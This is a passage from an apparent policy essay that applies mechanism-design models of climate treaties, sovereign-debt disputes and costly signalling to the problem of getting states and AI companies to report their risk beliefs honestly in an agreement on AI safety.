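The parties could find this narrow range of terms only if they knew one another's weights. *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013) models a treaty between a very large number of countries, each of which privately knows its own cost of cutting emissions. This cost includes political opposition, which outsiders can hardly measure. A country's cost for an effort of e is e²/(2θ), which is lower when θ is higher. A fraction α of the benefit goes to the country itself, and the rest goes to the whole world. A country acting alone chooses an effort of αθ, but the efficient effort is θ.

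Countries in this model can free-ride by staying out of the treaty, or by joining and exaggerating their costs so that they have to cut emissions less. The treaty can discourage exaggeration by charging a larger fee to countries that claim high costs, in return for requiring less effort from them. But the larger fee gives countries whose costs really are high more reason to stay out. The best mechanism raises the fee until the highest-cost countries are only just willing to join, paying exactly what the other countries' extra effort is worth to them. Almost every country then cuts emissions by less than the efficient amount.

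Full efficiency is possible when most of the benefit goes abroad, because every country then has a lot to lose if the treaty collapses. If θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, full efficiency is possible only when α is at most 50%.

A menu of two options comes close to the best mechanism. A country can pay a small fee and carry on as before, or pay a larger fee and receive a subsidy of 1 − α for each unit of effort. With α at 65%, the formulas give fees of about 0.14 and 0.52, and the 30% of countries with the highest costs choose the smaller fee. Like the menus of contingent contracts described earlier, this menu sorts countries by their choices, so they don't have to report anything.

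Martimort and Sand-Zantman report that total welfare under the menu is 10.7% lower than under the best mechanism in this case, and less than 2% lower when α is 85%. These percentages look unreliable, because the welfare totals behind them are lower than what their formulas give for no treaty. Recalculation from the formulas shows that the menu achieves about 77% of the possible gain from cooperation in the first case, compared with 91% for the best mechanism. In the second case, the figures are 37% and 47%. The menu performs well compared with the best mechanism, but even the best mechanism loses more than half of the gain when α is high.

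All these results assume that a single refusal ends the treaty. If the others would continue without it, a country that refuses avoids the fee and loses nothing, because each country is too small to affect the total. Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove that in that case no treaty can improve on business as usual. If the others could instead threaten to stop all effort, full efficiency would always be possible, but they would harm themselves by carrying out the threat.

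Weak enforcement makes matters worse. Some high-cost countries' only duty under the treaty is to pay a fee. If the fee is due after everyone has chosen their effort, these countries can withhold it and still benefit from that effort. The threat of ending the treaty next year doesn't deter them, because they were only just willing to join. The treaty therefore has to offer them better terms, which leaves less money to reward effort elsewhere.

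The model better fits a government that exaggerates the cost of a limit on AI than one that misstates its belief about the risk. In the model, effort is also equally useful wherever it happens. A state with a large AI industry would probably have high costs and choose to pay the small fee and carry on. That may be acceptable for carbon dioxide, since a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, but it would be a poor outcome for AI if the danger came mainly from the few states that had paid to continue.

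### When states will not pay one another

If governments refuse to make payments to one another, their reports may become useless. *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons* (Harrison and Lagunoff, 2013) models countries that share a resource, such as the carbon stored in forests and fossil fuels. Each country privately learns over time how much it needs to use. If countries are patient enough, the best agreement they would keep voluntarily does not depend on what they report about their needs. Two countries that looked alike at the start always have the same quota as each other, even if one later needs far more.

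Each country would like to use more than its quota, so a quota that rose with claimed need would attract false claims. A treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI models would face the same problem if states could raise their limits by claiming special needs. Ignoring such claims would remove the reason to lie, but nobody would learn anything from them.

Harrison and Lagunoff show that payments like those in Arrow's mechanism would restore efficient quotas. But in the climate case, some of the money would probably have to flow from poor countries to rich ones. Harrison and Lagunoff consider this politically unrealistic and see more promise in collecting data that governments cannot filter.

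### Collecting from a state

Contingent contracts require someone to collect what a state owes after the trigger, which can be slow, as Argentina's creditors have found. In July 2026, a US appeals court upheld the recognition of an award of about $391 million over Argentina's 2008 expropriation of two airlines, according to MercoPress' *US court upholds $390 million judgment against Argentina over Aerolíneas* (2026). A month earlier, Argentina's Congress had approved a payment of $171 million to two investment funds to settle the last lawsuits from the country's 2001 default. Diamante's *Tras 25 años, la Argentina cerró el último capítulo del default* (2026) reports that the funds accepted 30–35% less than the final court judgments.

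The prospect of such a discount would also make a state's choice of contract harder to interpret. In the earlier menu, a party could pay 12 units now, or 2 now and 40 more after a warning event. If it expected to settle the 40 units for about 27, it would pay now only if it thought the event at least 37% likely, up from 25%. A state that chose to pay later might therefore think the event unlikely, or might expect to bargain the bill down.

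Argentina's creditors could at least go to court. Barrett notes that the International Court of Justice can press states to honour a treaty, but that no institution can force them to. He also reports that states nearly always comply with the treaties they sign, partly because a reputation for breaking them would make future agreements harder to reach. Compliance may also be high partly because governments avoid treaties they would later want to break.

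### Who decides what happened

Before anyone can collect on a contingent contract, the parties have to agree on whether the trigger occurred. Argentina issued securities that worked much like such a contract in its 2005 and 2010 debt restructuring. The restructuring gave creditors 25–35% of what Argentina originally owed them, according to the judgment published by Brick Court Chambers. Each year's payment depended on economic output, and one condition was that growth exceed a set path. The contract measured both in the prices of a base year, initially 1993.

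In March 2014 Argentina stopped publishing output in 1993 prices and switched to 2004 prices, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). Mondaq's *High Court rules against Republic of Argentina* reports that it then paid nothing on its GDP-linked securities for 2013 or any later year. Four funds sued in 2019 and accused Argentina of changing the base year to avoid paying, according to *Bondholders Awarded €1.33 billion in GDP-Linked Securities Dispute with Argentina* by Brattle, which worked for the funds. Statistical offices also update base years for ordinary reasons, so the change alone doesn't establish a motive.

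In April 2023, the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest in a case that began with a payment for 2013. Argentina appealed and lost in June 2024 (39 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*, 2024). Two years later, the dispute was still open and Argentina faced new claims (Maza, *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026). Money for AI safety that arrived thirteen years after a warning event would probably be useless.

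Argentina's government owed the money and also published the statistic that determined the debt. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it relied on each state's own testing institute. Economists have long-standing rules for measuring output, and English law governed Argentina's securities. An AI agreement would have neither advantage, so rival governments would first have to agree on a judge and on whose evidence the judge could see. Careful wording of the trigger would reduce disputes, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular incident met it.

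### Secret evidence

Governments have sometimes dealt with private information by setting up a way to check it before they negotiate. Thirty-five countries signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. It contained no emission limits but created a system for collecting and monitoring national data, and eight more detailed protocols followed.

Slechten's *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* uses this example to motivate a model in which two countries can have an agency certify their costs before the talks. Costs take the same form as in Martimort and Sand-Zantman's model. If the countries share the benefits equally, the formulas imply that they can reach an efficient agreement without certification only if the highest possible θ is at most twice the lowest. Above that ratio, the country with higher costs would rather walk away than accept terms that get the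 other to report its costs honestly.

Certification solves this problem when uncertainty is fairly small, because certifying one country is enough. It also works when uncertainty is very large, because both countries know that certifying only one would rarely be enough, so both agree to it. When uncertainty is moderate, each country hopes that the other's certification will be enough, and no payment between them persuades both to accept certification. The agreement can then fail even if a trusted agency is available.

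Evidence about AI systems is harder to certify than evidence about emissions because inspectors might learn how to build the system they are checking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, and describes this conflict between verification and secrecy. A rival would need to know that the declared systems lack dangerous abilities and that no undeclared system exists. Checking for undeclared systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

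An agency that certified only a test score would reveal less. But a government could still choose which models to submit, and rivals might learn from a high score that a valuable capability was within reach.

### Too few parties to hide among

Several mechanisms work best when there are many parties and no outsider can tell who reported what. Few governments have leading AI companies, so it would be easy to infer what each one reported. In the three-party example, anyone who saw the Lindahl prices could work out each party's weight. Even if the prices were secret, C could subtract its own weight from the total of 12 and learn that A's and B's weights add up to 10. A government therefore has to consider how rivals will use its report in other negotiations.

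When an agreement has only a few large parties, each can also decide whether it survives. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the relevant emissions had ratified it. Such a rule makes the threat to abandon an agreement more credible, because the remaining members would have no treaty. But after the United States withdrew in 2001, the rule let Russia decide whether the treaty took effect.

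In the three-party example, a rule requiring all three signatures would reduce the total that the parties need from 44 units to 27. B and C could then each hold out for most of the remaining 9 units. The rule also wouldn't stop A and B from signing a new agreement if C refused.

### Whose belief a state would report

Scoring rules are designed for a reporter who has a belief and bears the consequences of misstating it. A state contains many people with different beliefs, and the official who signs a report may not bear those consequences.

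President Donald Trump's statements on AI in autumn 2026 show how hard it can be to identify a single belief behind a leader's words. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

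These statements could reflect a changing view of the danger, a steady view expressed to different audiences, or a concern about China that has little to do with the probability of catastrophe. None of them gives a numerical probability, and Trump's view may differ from those of the intelligence agencies, Congress or the companies that run the tests.

The choice of who reports a state's belief can matter more than any strategic lie. Suppose A's intelligence agency believes the risk is 15% but its head of government believes it is 2%. Either could report honestly, but the agency's estimate gives A a weight of 6 and leads to an efficient effort of 36 units, while the leader's estimate lowers these to 0.8 and about 11.6.

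Payments in the distant future make this worse. A leader who expects to leave office before the state pays its score has no personal reason to report accurately. If a contribution is due now, the leader does best to report zero risk, but under the loans described earlier, the leader does best to report 100% and leave the debt to a successor.

A new government may also disown its predecessor's estimate. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the type shift problem, in which rivals who believe a government's present intentions still cannot be sure that these will last. A permanent national panel would give a steadier estimate, but governments would appoint its members, and a leader who disagreed with the panel would not have to act on its estimate.

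### Repeated dealings, trade penalties and deposits

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish a broken promise by ending cooperation. Suppose the three parties face the same decision every year and divide the 9-unit gain from cooperation equally. A, B and C contribute 24, 9 and 3 units and receive net benefits of 12, 15 and 9. If A withholds its contribution, effort falls to 12 units and A gets about 20.8 a year, which is 8.8 more than if it contributed. Once the others notice and stop cooperating, A gets 3 units a year less than it would under continued cooperation. At an interest rate of 5%, A does better by contributing if the others would notice within about six years.

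Under Lindahl shares, by contrast, B and C would lose nothing by cheating, because they do equally well without an agreement. Repeated dealings therefore help only if every party gains from the agreement. Harstad adds that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out.

AI may weaken this incentive because a single breach could bring a lasting advantage. A party that secretly developed a decisive military capability would have little reason to fear losing 3 units a year. As Patell and Guest put it, a state with such an advantage might outgrow the international system, which would leave others no way to punish it.

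Trade penalties can deter refusal from the start. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. In the three-party example, suppose each member cuts off trade worth 2.5 units to each outsider. If the other two have joined, B gets 11 units outside instead of 16, and C gets 5 instead of 10. Each now prefers to join. But if nobody else has joined, there is no penalty, so such treaties depend on enough states joining early. Barrett compares joining under trade sanctions to a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others are doing.

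For AI, members could deny outsiders advanced chips or access to their best models. This would put the most pressure on countries that rely on imports, and less on a state with its own chips and leading companies, which may be the state whose participation matters most. A state that joins to keep its trade also still has the same reason to misstate its belief.

The Montreal Protocol also included payments to developing countries. Barrett argues that these payments mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

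Deposits address the problem of collecting a penalty. In the repeated example, suppose A places money with a neutral custodian and loses it if A withholds its contribution. A deposit of 9 units is enough to deter A if the others always notice the withholding. If they notice only a quarter of the time, the deposit has to be about 35 units. The custodian must still decide whether A broke the agreement, so the parties need a judge they all trust. They also need to keep the money where neither A nor its rivals could seize it.

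### Signals of restraint

A state may understate the risk because it fears that slowing down would leave it vulnerable to a rival. It would have less reason to do so if the rival could show that it would not exploit a lead. Patell and Guest compare several ways the United States could show this, and find that simply spending money is a poor one.

Suppose a restrained state and an aggressive one would each gain 50 units by reassuring rivals who might otherwise attack. The aggressive state would later gain another 500 by using its AI advantage against them. If sending a reassuring signal means giving up 40 units, both states still benefit from sending it, so rivals can't tell from the signal which kind of state they face. A public promise works better in principle because breaking it damages the state's reputation. But that damage may be small compared with a gain of 500 units, and voters may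 not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary.

A refundable deposit can make even the aggressive state prefer to keep its promise. If exploiting its advantage meant forfeiting a deposit of 600 units, the state would end up 100 units worse off. Rivals still don't learn which kind of state they face, but it matters less. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, though governments have little experience with them. The deposits might also have to be enormous, since a sum that looks large today could soon seem trivial if AI brought rapid economic growth.

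Smaller signals may be enough if rivals are unsure that AI could bring such an advantage, or think the advantage would be temporary. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, such as regular diplomacy and limits on what AI systems will help their operators do. These measures could make it less dangerous for a government to say honestly how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, but they would not reveal what it believes.

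### Firms under one government

A single government can remove several of these obstacles for companies on its territory. It can make participation a condition of training or selling AI models, appoint one regulator to judge incidents, and use its courts to collect payments. It can also inspect confidential tests without showing them to competitors and require a named executive to sign each report.

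Compelling companies to take part does not by itself make them honest. If A, B and C were companies, they would still understate their weights under Lindahl shares. Clarke–Groves charges would be easier to use among companies than among states, because the government could make C stay in despite its loss, and the treasury could take the surplus.

However, companies do not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose each company can lose at most its assets of 100 units, while its belief about the risk stays the same. The three weights fall to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the efficient effort, by the companies' own valuations, falls from 36 units to 2.25. Even if every company honestly reported what safety is worth to it, the result would be far too little safety. The government could use its own estimate of the harm and ask the companies only for probabilities, but it would then be relying on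 a scoring rule again, without knowing the companies' stakes in the decision. A company can hide the cost of a delay from its own government as well as from a foreign one.

Companies can also threaten to move abroad, and the few that lead the field can coordinate their reports. The regulator may have a stake of its own, since a government that wants powerful models for its armed forces is not a neutral judge of whether their developers should slow down. Patell and Guest point out that the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

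Rivals may not distinguish a country's companies from its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at Go, as a sign of American state power. A domestic rule therefore also affects a government's position abroad. If A's government considers only A's benefit when deciding how much safety effort to demand from its companies, it will require 9 units, the same amount A would supply without an international agreement.
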